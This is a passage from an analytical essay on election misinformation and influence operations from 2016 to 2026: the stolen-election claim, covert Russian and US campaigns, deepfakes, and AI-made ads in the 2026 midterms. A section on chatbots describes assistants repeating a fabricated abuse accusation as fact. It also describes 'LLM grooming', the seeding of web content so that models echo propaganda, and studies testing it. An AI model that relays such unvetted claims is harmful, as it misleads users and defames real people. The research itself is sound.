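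Between 3 September and 19 November the partnership opened 639 files on misleading content about voting, and 72 per cent of them concerned attempts to discredit the result. It then examined 153 of the stories on Twitter, where they accounted for 21.9 million tweets and retweets. The most popular, with 7.2 million, was the false claim that software from Dominion Voting Systems had switched votes to Joe Biden. Dominion later sued several of the people and companies that repeated it.

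A few accounts came up again and again. The partnership listed 21 that had each written widely shared posts about at least ten of the stories. The table shows seven of them:

| Twitter account | Followers | Stories | Retweets of its posts on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 89.0 million | 21 | 1,939,000 |
| James O'Keefe, head of the activist group Project Veritas | 1.0 million | 12 | 625,000 |
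| Eric Trump | 4.6 million | 16 | 484,000 |
| Donald Trump Jr. | 6.4 million | 24 | 460,000 |
| James Woods, actor | 2.7 million | 27 | 404,000 |
| Mike Roman, Trump campaign official | 30,000 | 10 | 129,000 |
| Breitbart News | 1.6 million | 10 | 38,000 |

All 21 accounts supported Trump. Their posts drew about 5.7 million retweets, a third of which went to Trump's own posts. Roman had a fiftieth of Breitbart's followers but got more than three times as many retweets, probably because larger accounts passed his posts on. Accounts in this network often shared one another's material, so a claim that reached one of them soon reached the others' followers.

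The same concentration was visible before election day. Qiu (2020), in *Trump allies are among the frequent purveyors of election misinformation*, reported the partnership's earlier finding that 20 accounts were behind a fifth of all shares of voting misinformation in its database.

Left-leaning accounts also spread some false stories, such as a video suggesting that the head of the postal service was hiding Biden ballots in Miami. But in the partnership's data, these accounts received 1.9 million retweets, many of them for corrections, compared with 17.8 million for right-leaning accounts.

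These counts depend on what the partnership noticed. Its analysts and the election officials who sent them reports were looking for misleading claims about voting, and they could search Twitter more easily than private Facebook groups or talk radio. *Repeat Spreaders and Election Delegitimization* (Kennedy, Wack and colleagues, 2022) uses a later, more complete version of the data and identifies 456 misleading stories, 307 of which cast doubt on the election's legitimacy. None of these figures measures how many people believed a story because of a tweet.

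### What followed

Trump's supporters organised under the slogan "Stop the Steal", first online and then at protests. On 6 January 2021, while Congress was certifying Biden's victory, Trump spoke at a rally near the White House. A mob that included many of his listeners broke into the Capitol to stop the certification. Researchers at the Election Integrity Partnership called the attack the culmination of months of false claims about the election. Brooking and Shapiro based their case against domestic misinformation largely on the attack.

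The connection between belief and action is unusually clear because the attackers said what they were trying to stop and why. They would have had no reason to be there if they had thought Trump lost fairly. It is less clear how much the false belief would have caused without his instructions. Millions of Americans believed the election was stolen but stayed at home. The crowd in Washington believed it too, but Trump had also invited them to come on a specific date and told them in a speech to march to the Capitol.

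In November 2020, about three in ten Americans told Monmouth University pollsters that Biden had won only through fraud. Almost the same share said so in the summer of 2023, after Trump and his allies had lost about sixty lawsuits and repeated counts had confirmed the results in contested states. Some respondents may have been expressing loyalty to Trump more than a considered opinion, but a belief that people profess for years can still affect which candidates and laws they support.

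Some of the people who ran the election suffered. Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer, falsely accused two election workers in Georgia, Ruby Freeman and her daughter Shaye Moss, of counting fake ballots. They received many threats, and Freeman left her home for safety. In June 2021 the Justice Department set up a task force on threats against election workers. In December 2023 a jury ordered Giuliani to pay Freeman and Moss $148 million.

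State legislatures also changed their voting rules. In March 2021, Georgia passed a law that required identification for postal ballots and restricted drop boxes. Its supporters said it would restore confidence in elections. Whether such laws count as damage is partly a matter of opinion, since people can favour stricter identification without believing that anyone stole an election. But the false claim had caused much of the loss of confidence. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, he granted clemency to roughly 1,500 people charged over the Capitol attack.

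### The foreign part in 2020

Foreign governments still tried to influence the 2020 election. The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), a declassified assessment by US intelligence agencies, concludes with high confidence that Vladimir Putin authorised operations to harm Biden, help Trump and weaken trust in the vote. It also concludes that Iran ran a covert campaign against Trump, and that China considered trying to influence the result but decided against it, although one senior intelligence officer thought China had taken some steps against Trump.

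The agencies had no sign that any foreign actor had altered voter registration, ballots, vote counting or the reporting of results. That contradicts some versions of the fraud claim, such as a rumour that China had smuggled in ballots already filled out for Biden.

Russia's main effort focused instead on allegations of corruption involving Biden's family and Ukraine. People linked to Russian intelligence passed them to American officials, journalists and associates of Trump. One of these people, the Ukrainian legislator Andriy Derkach, released audio recordings on four occasions, and his network helped produce a documentary that aired on an American television channel.

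Russian accounts also promoted the stolen-election claim by attacking postal voting, accusing Democrats of fraud and repeating what Trump said about the results, but they were few compared with the Americans promoting it. Fewer than 1 per cent of the partnership's files on voting misinformation related to foreign interference.

That percentage understates Russia's overall role in the election, because stories about Biden and Ukraine were outside the partnership's scope and its analysts could not identify every disguised foreign account. The National Intelligence Council does not say how much any of the foreign efforts achieved, since US intelligence agencies don't study American public opinion. It says that removing accounts, imposing sanctions and warning the public probably disrupted some of them.

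### How far the comparison holds

The table compares the two campaigns, leaving out the hacked emails.

| | Russian social media campaign, 2016 | Stolen-election claim, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | The Internet Research Agency | Trump, his family and his campaign, with many supporters joining in on their own |
| Who seemed to be speaking | Unknown Americans | The president, celebrities, news outlets and ordinary voters |
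| Reach | About 32 million Twitter users potentially, most of them rarely | No comparable estimate; at least 21.9 million tweets and retweets, besides television and radio |
| Who spread it | Mostly ordinary users, through retweets | Politicians, partisan media, influencers and their followers |
| What it changed | No detectable link to opinions or votes on Twitter | Lasting belief in fraud among a large minority, the Capitol attack, threats and new laws |
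| Evidence for the change | Surveys of the same people over time | Polls, court records and events |

The stolen-election claim did more visible damage than the Russian campaign, but its domestic origin is only one possible reason. Readers in 2016 thought they were hearing from Americans, so a preference for fellow Americans can't explain why the Russian posts achieved so little. The more obvious difference is that the Russian accounts belonged to unknown people, while Trump was the most famous politician in the country.

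Trump was also president, so reporters covered his statements. His party supported him, and he repeated the claim for months. No foreigner could have held that position, which supports the premise about domestic audiences, but almost no other American could have held it either. The Arizona voter who complained about felt-tip pens was just as American as Trump, but the complaint spread across the country only through people like Kirk.

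Trump's stolen-election claim in 2020 was harmful partly because he was a famous domestic speaker and partly because he had lost. After the 2016 election he had also claimed falsely, as president-elect and then as president, that he lost the popular vote because millions of people voted illegally. But he had won the presidency, so his supporters had no result to overturn.

To affect the 2016 result, the Russian accounts had to change how people voted or whether they voted. In 2020, by contrast, Trump told people who had already voted for him that he had really won, which most of them would have liked to be true. Hackenburg and colleagues found in their petition experiments that getting supporters to act can be easier than changing people's minds.

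Finally, researchers judged the two by different standards. For 2016 they asked whether people who saw more Russian posts changed their minds more than others did. If they applied this test to tweets about fraud in 2020, they might also find little effect, because the people who saw most of them were probably committed Republicans who already believed Trump. Critics of the 2020 claim instead cite polls and the attack on the Capitol. The Russian campaign also had some consequences by that looser standard. Bail and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that its accounts got real activists to attend rallies, and the campaign left many Americans doubting that their president had won fairly.

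A fairer test would use the summer and autumn of 2020, when Russian accounts and the American president were making the same accusation about postal ballots to the same public. Trump's version reached far more people. It is unknown whether it was also more convincing per person, because no study has compared people who heard the accusation from Trump with people who saw it only from a disguised Russian account.

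## Foreign operations that pass as local

The Russian accounts of 2016 used American names but had no reputations. Later operators have tried to gain credibility by paying real writers and commentators, impersonating people who say a politician wronged them, and inventing a research institute. AI chatbots have also repeated foreign fabrications as fact.

### Hired writers and commentators

In 2020, people linked to the Internet Research Agency ran Peace Data, a website that posed as an independent news organisation for left-wing readers. Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) investigated the site for the research firm Graphika and reported in *IRA Again* that six of its supposed staff had computer-generated faces. But many of the articles came from real freelancers, typically beginners, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), more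 than twenty journalists around the world learned the truth on 1 September 2020, when Facebook and Twitter announced that they had removed the network. One writer told Business Insider (2020) that the offer had come in a direct message on Twitter. The site paid about $200 an article.

Freelancers who write good English don't make the mistakes that exposed earlier Russian operations. But Nimmo and colleagues point out that each freelancer was also a potential witness. A language model can now write fluent English without that risk, but it can't provide a real person's name and career.

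Peace Data found almost no English-speaking readers. It published more than 500 articles in English between February and August 2020, yet its English Facebook page had only 198 likes. If the site commissioned half of those articles at $200 each, it spent about $250 for every like. The Arabic page had 14,000 likes, but more than 9,600 of them came from a single post. A nearly identical post the day before had drawn eight likes, so those likes were probably fake. Acting on a tip from the FBI, Facebook removed the pages about three months after they opened, so the site may not have had time to build an audience.

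Tenet Media, a company in Tennessee, began with people who already had an audience. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had lost its American distributors after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva* (2024), prosecutors allege that two RT employees then secretly funded and directed an American video company, using nearly $10 million sent through foreign shell companies. The indictment does not name the company, but CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* identifies it as Tenet.

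Tenet's two founders had worked for RT under its own name and knew that the name put Americans off. In a private message from February 2022, a producer told one of them that many people had agreed to an interview but backed out when they heard it was for RT, so the producer had stopped mentioning the broadcaster. This is only an anecdote, but it is evidence from outside surveys that a speaker's standing matters, since these people backed out before anyone had told them what RT would say.

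Prosecutors say the founders and the RT employees deceived Tenet's two best-known commentators, who had 2.4 million and 1.3 million YouTube subscribers. The commentators believed their sponsor was a wealthy financier called Eduard Grigoriann, who did not exist. One asked for information about him, received a one-page profile and agreed to work with the company. Michigan Public's *How Russian operatives covertly hired U.S. influencers to create viral videos* (2024) reports that federal officials also described the influencers as unwitting.

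One commentator's contract was worth $400,000 a month plus a $100,000 signing bonus, and the other's paid $100,000 for each weekly video. One of the founders had warned that advertising and sponsorship were unlikely to cover these costs, but the supposed investor's representative wanted to go ahead.

Tenet published nearly 2,000 videos in less than a year, and they drew more than 16 million views on YouTube, an average of about 8,000 each. Most of the two commentators' subscribers therefore do not seem to have followed them to the new channel. The whole $10 million comes to about 60 cents per YouTube view, twelve times the five cents that Chen and colleagues used for a YouTube advertisement. The real cost per view is lower, because Tenet also published on TikTok, Instagram and X. People who choose to watch a commentator are probably also more attentive than people waiting for an advertisement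 to end.

It is unclear what influence RT's money bought. The commentators did not all share the same views, and prosecutors allege only that the videos' subjects and content often suited Russia's interest in dividing Americans. Commentators who sincerely held their opinions might have expressed them without RT's help. In that case, the money bought some extra videos and promotion, and nobody has measured their effect.

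### Invented witnesses

The fake Cartier intern of 2023 was an early product of the operation Microsoft later labelled Storm-1516. Linvill told Michigan Public (2024) that he considered it "IRA 2.0", run by the same people and network as the Internet Research Agency. According to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), France's agency for detecting foreign interference counted 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025. Of these, 35 targeted Ukraine's leaders and about 20 elections in Europe and the United States.

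Many of these operations rely on someone who claims to have seen or suffered wrongdoing. In October 2024, a video falsely accused Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, of abusing a former student. The AI Incident Database's *Purported Deepfake Allegedly Misattributes Claims to Former Student* records that the video used a real former student's stolen identity and reportedly reached millions of people. Specialists quoted in WIRED's *Russian Propaganda Unit Appears to Be Behind Spread of False Tim Walz* (2024) linked the claims to Storm-1516, and US intelligence later did the same.

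Two years later the operation apparently tried the same thing in Texas. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began, an account on X posted videos of a young man who said that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, had sexually assaulted him in 2012. Talarico had taught at the San Antonio school the account named, and the account used a real former pupil's name. *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reports that Lead Stories reached the former pupil by telephone the next day. He said he was not the man in the video, that Talarico had never abused him and that somebody had probably taken the pictures from his Facebook page.

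An online detection tool rated the videos more than 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, but the denial is itself strong evidence, and Hany Farid, a deepfake expert at Dartmouth College, also judged that AI had probably produced the video. The link to Russia is probable but not certain. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports Linvill's finding that accounts sharing the new material had previously shared material from Storm-1516. Graphika's analysts also connected the video to the operation.

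People listen to a false accuser for a different reason than they listen to a foreigner posing as a Texan with opinions about taxes. They may feel that they have no right to dismiss someone who says he was a victim, wherever he comes from. Impersonating a real pupil made the story more believable because people could confirm that he had attended the school, but the real pupil could also deny the story.

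Another October video targeted Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio, with what looked like a local newscast. It attributed invented allegations to a former intern, who told the Associated Press that she had not made them. YAC News, a little-known outlet, reports that a third video attacked Troy Jackson in Maine, and that both it and the Brown video added synthetic voices to genuine local broadcasts. If so, the operators were exploiting trust in a television station, much as the false WhatsApp messages in Vaccari's experiment exploited the BBC's name.

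The Talarico video had more than 850,000 views in its first day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. X suspended the account, but copies of the video were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares. The number of Texas voters who saw it must be lower than the view count, because some people watched more than once and others lived elsewhere. If a quarter of the views came from different Texas voters, and the video turned one in a hundred of them against Talarico, he lost about 2,100 votes.

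Talarico won anyway, becoming the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). His win doesn't show that the video was harmless. The videos also harmed people who weren't candidates. The former pupil had to deny publicly that he had been abused, and the former intern said the Ohio video damaged her reputation as well as Brown's.

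Larger audience figures for Storm-1516 call for caution. A summary in NewsGuard's *Reports* credits 30 of its false claims about France and Germany with "hundreds of millions of viewers". The two countries together have about 150 million inhabitants, so the figure must either count the same people repeatedly or include many people elsewhere.

### An invented institute

The International Burke Institute, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, relied on the authority of experts rather than personal testimony. Its website listed a street address in Israel and claimed the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site credited a study of migration policy to an Australian professor of food science.

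This borrowed scholarship included the institute's own "sovereignty index", which rated countries for independence and presented Russia favourably. Reports based on it attacked France, Germany and the European Union. An index can look like research even when its creators chose the criteria to produce the ranking they wanted, and readers can't fact-check a score as easily as a claim about a jewellery receipt.

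AI played a small part in the operation. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the website, and told it to remove any signs that they were Russian. OpenAI's models did not write the site's articles. One article called Germany's former governing parties "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because a machine translator had left the Russian word for "traffic light" untranslated.

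The institute's posts typically got few views, but Telegram channels connected to the operation generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Follower counts don't show how many followers are real or read the posts. OpenAI put the whole campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale. It also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine what connection they had with the operators in Russia.

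This case is an imperfect fit for an argument about compatriots, because the institute claimed to be Israeli and so was openly foreign to its German, French and American readers. Its operators had to hide that they were Russian, but they seem to have thought that an apparently neutral expert from a third country would be credible enough.

### Chatbots and data voids

People who want to check a rumour may now ask a chatbot. The morning after the Talarico video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, the AI Overview at the top of Google's search results and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. The sources that AI Overview cited did not mention it.

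Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis, once directed the US intelligence centre that tracked foreign influence. She argues that chatbots have become a new channel for laundering claims, because they give a claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post". The user sees a familiar American product and may never learn that the claim came from an account created to spread it. Someone who asks about an accusation has probably already heard it, so the answer may do the most harm by appearing to be a second source.

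The most likely explanation for these errors is a data void, a subject on which reliable information is scarce or doesn't exist yet. There was certainly one here, since Lead Stories found no report of the accusation from an established outlet when it searched Google News and Yahoo News on 21 October. In this situation, a search engine can return a thin or irrelevant list of links, and the user may notice. A chatbot is more likely to turn the little it finds into a confident paragraph, unless its developers have trained it to warn users when evidence is thin.

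Some researchers suspect that Russia is creating such material for AI systems to find, a tactic often called "LLM grooming". According to Lawfare, the Pravda network's 150 or so Moscow-based sites publish tens of thousands of articles a week, apparently more to influence search engines and AI models than to attract human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims a third of the time.

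Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four copies of each chatbot in Britain and four in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported the false claim. The network's sites were cited in 34 answers, only four of which used them to support a false claim.

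The researchers reasoned that successful seeding would make Pravda sites appear in answers to all kinds of questions, while data voids would make them appear only where other sources were missing. Each question produced 32 answers, which gives these rates:

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
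| Specific claims from NewsGuard's test | 5 | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Obscure claims found in Pravda articles | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The pattern fits data voids well, but the evidence is more limited than it might seem from the total of 416 answers. Copies of the same chatbot mostly gave the same answer, and almost all the citations came from Copilot. There were only three broad questions, so a different choice of topics might have changed the result. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones and for including in its count some answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

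The two explanations are also compatible. If a propagandist invents a secret laboratory, nobody else will have written about it, so the story creates its own data void. A network that publishes thousands of such stories could be seeding AI systems deliberately and still appear only in answers to obscure questions. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. Their results are therefore better evidence that seeding has had little success than that nobody is attempting it.

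A chatbot can pick up a false claim from its training data or from a live web search. In the Talarico case, the chatbots must have found the accusation through search, because training takes far longer than a day. Brandt thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots. Posting a sensational claim to attract voters would have been enough for search tools to find it, so accidental uptake is the simpler explanation.

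Chatbots do much better once somebody has investigated a claim. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test using 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, all of which NewsGuard had fact-checked. Reporters and NewsGuard researchers asked six chatbots two questions about each story. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. AI summaries in search engines did worse than both the chatbots and ordinary search results, and Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories.

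Google objected that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use. That is a fair point about the overall risk, but a question about a candidate can become common overnight when a video about him spreads. The companies haven't published how many people asked about Talarico before the answers changed. Outsiders can't use the Breakout Scale to measure this reach, because they can't see answers in private conversations the way they can count shares of a post.

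The clearest sign so far that a state can influence chatbots on a large scale comes from control of its own media. NPR cites a study in *Nature* that found models described China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers found a similar pattern in other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls most of what is published in a language can influence the models without planning to, while a foreign operator seeking the same effect has to compete with everyone else writing in that language.

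### A covert campaign against a vaccine

Most of these operations reached few people or did little documented harm. The US military's campaign in the Philippines is the best reason not to assume that this will always be true. Chris Bing and Joel Schectman revealed in *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (Reuters, 2024) that the military used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to attack the quality of Chinese masks and test kits and of the Sinovac vaccine, the first Covid-19 vaccine available there.

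The campaign began in 2020 and ended in 2021, before operators had today's language models. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions from former military officials. Most were created in the summer of 2020, and many used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". The military later expanded the effort to Central Asia and the Middle East, where it told Muslims that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatin and so be forbidden under Islamic law. Sinovac had said its vaccine contained no pork products.

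The campaign's origin is unusually well established. A senior Defense Department official acknowledged to Reuters that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine. Reuters later reported that the department had also acknowledged to the Philippine government that US messaging had questioned Sinovac's safety and effectiveness, and that the department had made "missteps".

The campaign's effect is unknown. The accounts had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters could not determine how many people saw the messages about vaccines or whether anyone died after refusing a vaccine because of them. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, partly because supplies were scarce. Confidence in vaccines had also fallen before the pandemic, after a scare over a dengue vaccine. Heidi Larson and colleagues found that the share of Filipinos who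 strongly agreed that vaccines were important dropped from 93 per cent in 2015 to 32 per cent in 2018.

Even a weak campaign could have killed people. Suppose the posts reached a million Filipinos and led 1 per cent of them to put off vaccination, and that one in a thousand of those people died of Covid-19 as a result. That would be ten deaths. A one-point persuasion effect is small by the standards of the survey experiments. Ten deaths would be impossible to detect in national statistics, but they would be worse than any harm that anyone has traced to Peace Data or Tenet.

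It is also unclear how much the local disguise helped. Filipinos have generally trusted the United States far more than China in opinion polls, so an open American warning might have persuaded as many people. The military may have used fake Filipino accounts mainly to be able to deny responsibility. The accounts could also draw on Filipinos' existing resentment of China over disputed waters and doubts about vaccines.

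### What operators pay for

Foreign states go to the trouble of hiring local voices because they think those voices serve them better than their own names would. This is only indirect evidence that people give compatriots more credence and standing, because it shows what the operators believe. The RT employees were spending a state's money and may have overpaid. In source experiments, people often accepted what an openly foreign outlet told them once they had read it.

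The prices also suggest that being local is worth much less than having an audience. Peace Data offered unknown freelancers about $200 an article, while Tenet paid a commentator with a large following $100,000 a video, 500 times as much. Both kinds of contributor were real people who did not know about the Russian money. A video costs more to make than an article, but hardly 500 times more, so most of the difference must be for the commentator's followers and fame.

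Paying to reach an existing audience doesn't guarantee that people will watch, as Tenet's average of 8,000 views per video suggests. Building an audience takes time. The radio station in the Central African Republic had been broadcasting for years before its operator started using Claude. The Talarico video got more views in a day than the average Tenet video did in months, but it depended on a shocking accusation that its supposed author could refute with a phone call.

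These cases are the strongest evidence against the idea that an operation's actual origin determines how dangerous it is. Tenet's commentators were Americans who may have believed everything they said. If the invented financier had been a real American, the videos would have been domestic, and viewers would have had the same reasons to believe them.

The argument from legitimacy therefore can't assume that only domestic speakers have a local voice. Foreign operators can sometimes acquire one, though they have rarely also built a large, lasting audience. The Philippine campaign suggests that on a matter of life and death, a disguised foreign operation might do grave harm without such an audience.

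## AI propaganda by domestic parties and governments

Parties and governments already have the kind of audience that Tenet Media's Russian sponsors tried to buy, and many use AI under their own names. The White House, for example, posts AI-generated content that praises President Trump and attacks his critics, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). People who see these posts know who is speaking, so any effect the posts have doesn't depend on hiding their source.

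### Four domestic uses of AI

Domestic propagandists differ in what they hide from their audience. Some hide nothing and publish declared satire, which is labeled or too obviously artificial to be mistaken for a recording. For example, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which campaigns for Republican Senate candidates, attacked Democrats in Michigan with an advertisement styled as a video game.

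Undisclosed AI advertising names its sponsor but doesn't disclose that AI made it. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified 164 AI-made advertisements in the US midterm campaign by early September, 69 per cent of which had no notice that AI was used. The missing notice matters much more when AI has invented the event that the advertisement is about than when it has only replaced stock footage of a handshake.

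Deceptive impersonation shows a real person saying or doing something they didn't, in a way viewers could believe. An advertisement in a Kentucky Republican primary showed Representative Thomas Massie dining, checking into a hotel and holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) identifies the scenes as deepfakes and reports that both sides in the primary used AI widely.

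Astroturfing hides the sponsor, as the Kenyan operator did by writing batches of fifty posts in the voices of ordinary citizens.

An advertisement can be satire to one viewer and deceive another. Someone who follows politics may take the Massie hotel scene for a crude joke, while someone who sees ten seconds of it on a phone may think it is evidence of an affair. Labels don't solve this completely, since anyone can crop them out before sharing the video.

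### Advertising in the 2026 US midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, conducted the most systematic count of AI-made advertisements in the midterms. Its researchers searched for advertisements with an AI disclaimer, followed news reports and looked for AI visuals in the broadcast, streaming and digital advertising they were already monitoring. When a coder suspected that an advertisement used AI, the team checked it before counting it.

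| Date of count | Advertisements found | Spending on them | Republican share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | – |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 83% |
| 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 88% |
| After the election | – | $187 million | – |

The October spending figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), and the number of advertisements comes from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The last figure comes from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), which credits the journalism institute Poynter. That figure probably also originated with the Wesleyan project, since Deck puts it at more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, which fits the project's finding of less than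 $50,000 for that election.

These sums are estimates of what sponsors paid to show the advertisements and exclude production costs. By October the average was about $620,000 per advertisement ($137 million / 220). AI can replace actors and a film crew, but a television station charges the same for thirty seconds of airtime whether or not an advertisement was made with AI. The midterms therefore fit the pattern of other AI propaganda, which has become cheap to produce but not to distribute.

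AI-made advertisements were also a small part of the campaign. In the two weeks to 11 October, advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races alone, more than three times the spending on AI-made advertisements that the project had found in all races up to that date.

The true total for AI is higher because nobody can reliably spot every use of it. Michael Franz, one of the directors of the Wesleyan Media Project, says in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that the team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. One deepfake it caught, from the race for governor of Maine, showed Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back as the candidate held a pile of cash. The list probably overrepresents advertisements like this compared with those in which AI only improved the lighting or wrote the script. In a survey that Greenwood cites, 83 per cent of political professionals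 said they used AI for work at least once a week.

The figures on disclosure have a similar bias. By October only 27 per cent of the advertisements had an AI disclaimer, and Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, link the missing disclaimers to a patchwork of state laws. But the researchers found some advertisements by searching for disclaimers, which made labelled ones easier to find, so the real share is probably lower. Sponsors also spent more on unlabelled advertisements. In the September count, these accounted for 78 per cent of the spending and averaged about $550,000 each, compared with $350,000 for labelled ones.

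Republican sponsors paid for 81 per cent of the advertisements in the October count and Democrats for 12 per cent. In an interview for Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, attributes the difference to Republicans' more favourable view of the technology. *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (Washington Examiner, 2026) found in June that campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents, whereas much of the Indian and Taiwanese material that Daepp's interviewees described promoted a politician.

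### The advertisements against James Talarico

Some of the most elaborate examples came from the Senate race in Texas. In March 2026 the NRSC released a realistic AI-generated video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, reading out social media posts he had written years earlier. The fake Talarico recites one about radicalised white men, then says, "So true. So true." The Express Tribune (2026) noted that the words "AI-generated" appeared in a corner in type that was easy to miss.

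This advertisement is hard to classify because the posts were genuine and a fact-checker could confirm the quotations, but Talarico had never read them with the facial expression and tone of voice shown in the video. An actor reading the same posts would have informed voters just as well without creating false evidence of how the candidate behaves.

Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, paid a six-figure sum for a campaign that included a 15-second song parody, in which a lifelike imitation of Talarico in a dress sings about transgender children. PolitiFact reports that the group posted six AI advertisements mocking him over several days. In one, he appears to call Jesus "a radical feminist". The group did not answer PolitiFact's questions.

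Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, also used a video of an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender. Talarico replied, "They are lying about a candidate in this race." He could answer Paxton directly because he knew who had made the video.

### Whether the advertisements worked

Talarico won even though his side accounted for only 27 per cent of the $96 million that advertisers spent on the race in the two weeks to 11 October. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertising.

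Testing whether the advertisements had any effect would take an experiment that showed some voters an AI-made attack, others a conventional version of the same attack, and the rest neither. No such study of the midterm advertisements seems to have appeared yet.

Calculations by Chen and colleagues allow a rough estimate. At their higher price for a YouTube advertisement, $100 per persuaded voter, $187 million would persuade 1.9 million people. At the $7 implied by their experts' median estimate, it would persuade almost 27 million, which is hard to believe because the campaign ended so badly for the side that did most of the spending. The lower figure is more plausible, but it comes from an experiment on immigration policy, and attacks on candidates may work less well. It also ignores the other party's advertising. Conventional advertisements might have persuaded as many people for the same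 money, so neither total measures what AI added.

Some Republican operatives worried that deepfakes would backfire because they thought most voters could now tell what was real. The evidence that they can is poor. In tests reported by Epoch AI, American adults did little better than guessing with recent AI images. Ridout says people may absorb a video's false claim even when they know the video is artificial. He also expects some voters to stop believing anything they see, which would damage trust without changing anyone's vote.

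### Comparison with foreign spending

Domestic sponsors spent $187 million on AI-made advertisements in 2026, far more than any known foreign operation spent on reaching American voters that year. RT's employees allegedly put nearly $10 million into Tenet Media in 2023 and 2024, about a nineteenth as much. Foreign governments don't publish their budgets for covert work, so the real difference may be smaller. Much of the domestic material was also ordinary campaigning, such as complaints about taxes illustrated with AI-generated pictures, and a fair comparison of misinformation would exclude such material. Nobody has calculated how much of the $187 million paid for false or misleading claims.

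The Texas race allows a closer comparison because domestic sponsors and a probably Russian operation attacked the same candidate. Citizens for Sanity spent a six-figure sum on its campaign. The operation's false accusation of sexual assault seems to have cost little to distribute, yet it drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, so spending is a poor measure of reach. Showing the candidate singing in a dress is ridicule, while the accusation was of a serious crime and would do more harm per person if viewers believed it.

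### Hungary's 2026 election

Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 also involved both open domestic use of AI and suspected Russian help for one side. In October 2025 Balázs Orbán, political director to Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, posted an AI-generated video in which the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, appeared to support pension cuts. In February 2026 the governing party, Fidesz, published an AI-generated video in which a small girl waits for her father, who is then shot as a prisoner of war. Its message was that the opposition would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine.

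The pension video used deceptive impersonation, while the war video was frightening fiction that impersonated nobody. Hungarians could easily identify the people behind both. Press reports before the vote also described Russian plans to help Orbán, partly through Hungarian influencers, but these plans are not evidence that many voters saw the resulting content.

Magyar's party, Tisza, won, ending Orbán's sixteen years in power. The defeat shows that a governing party with AI tools and a friendly press can lose. The result doesn't help distinguish the effects of domestic and foreign influence, because both were meant to help Orbán. The same problem arises in Texas, where the Republican advertisements and the Russian-linked video both targeted Talarico.

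### Cyborg propaganda

Parties have another resource that money can't easily buy, which is supporters who are willing to speak for them. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, use "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which many real people post AI-written versions of a central message from their own accounts. They compare it with older methods by asking whose identity is on the account and who writes the text:

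| | Fake identity | Real identity |
|---|---|---|
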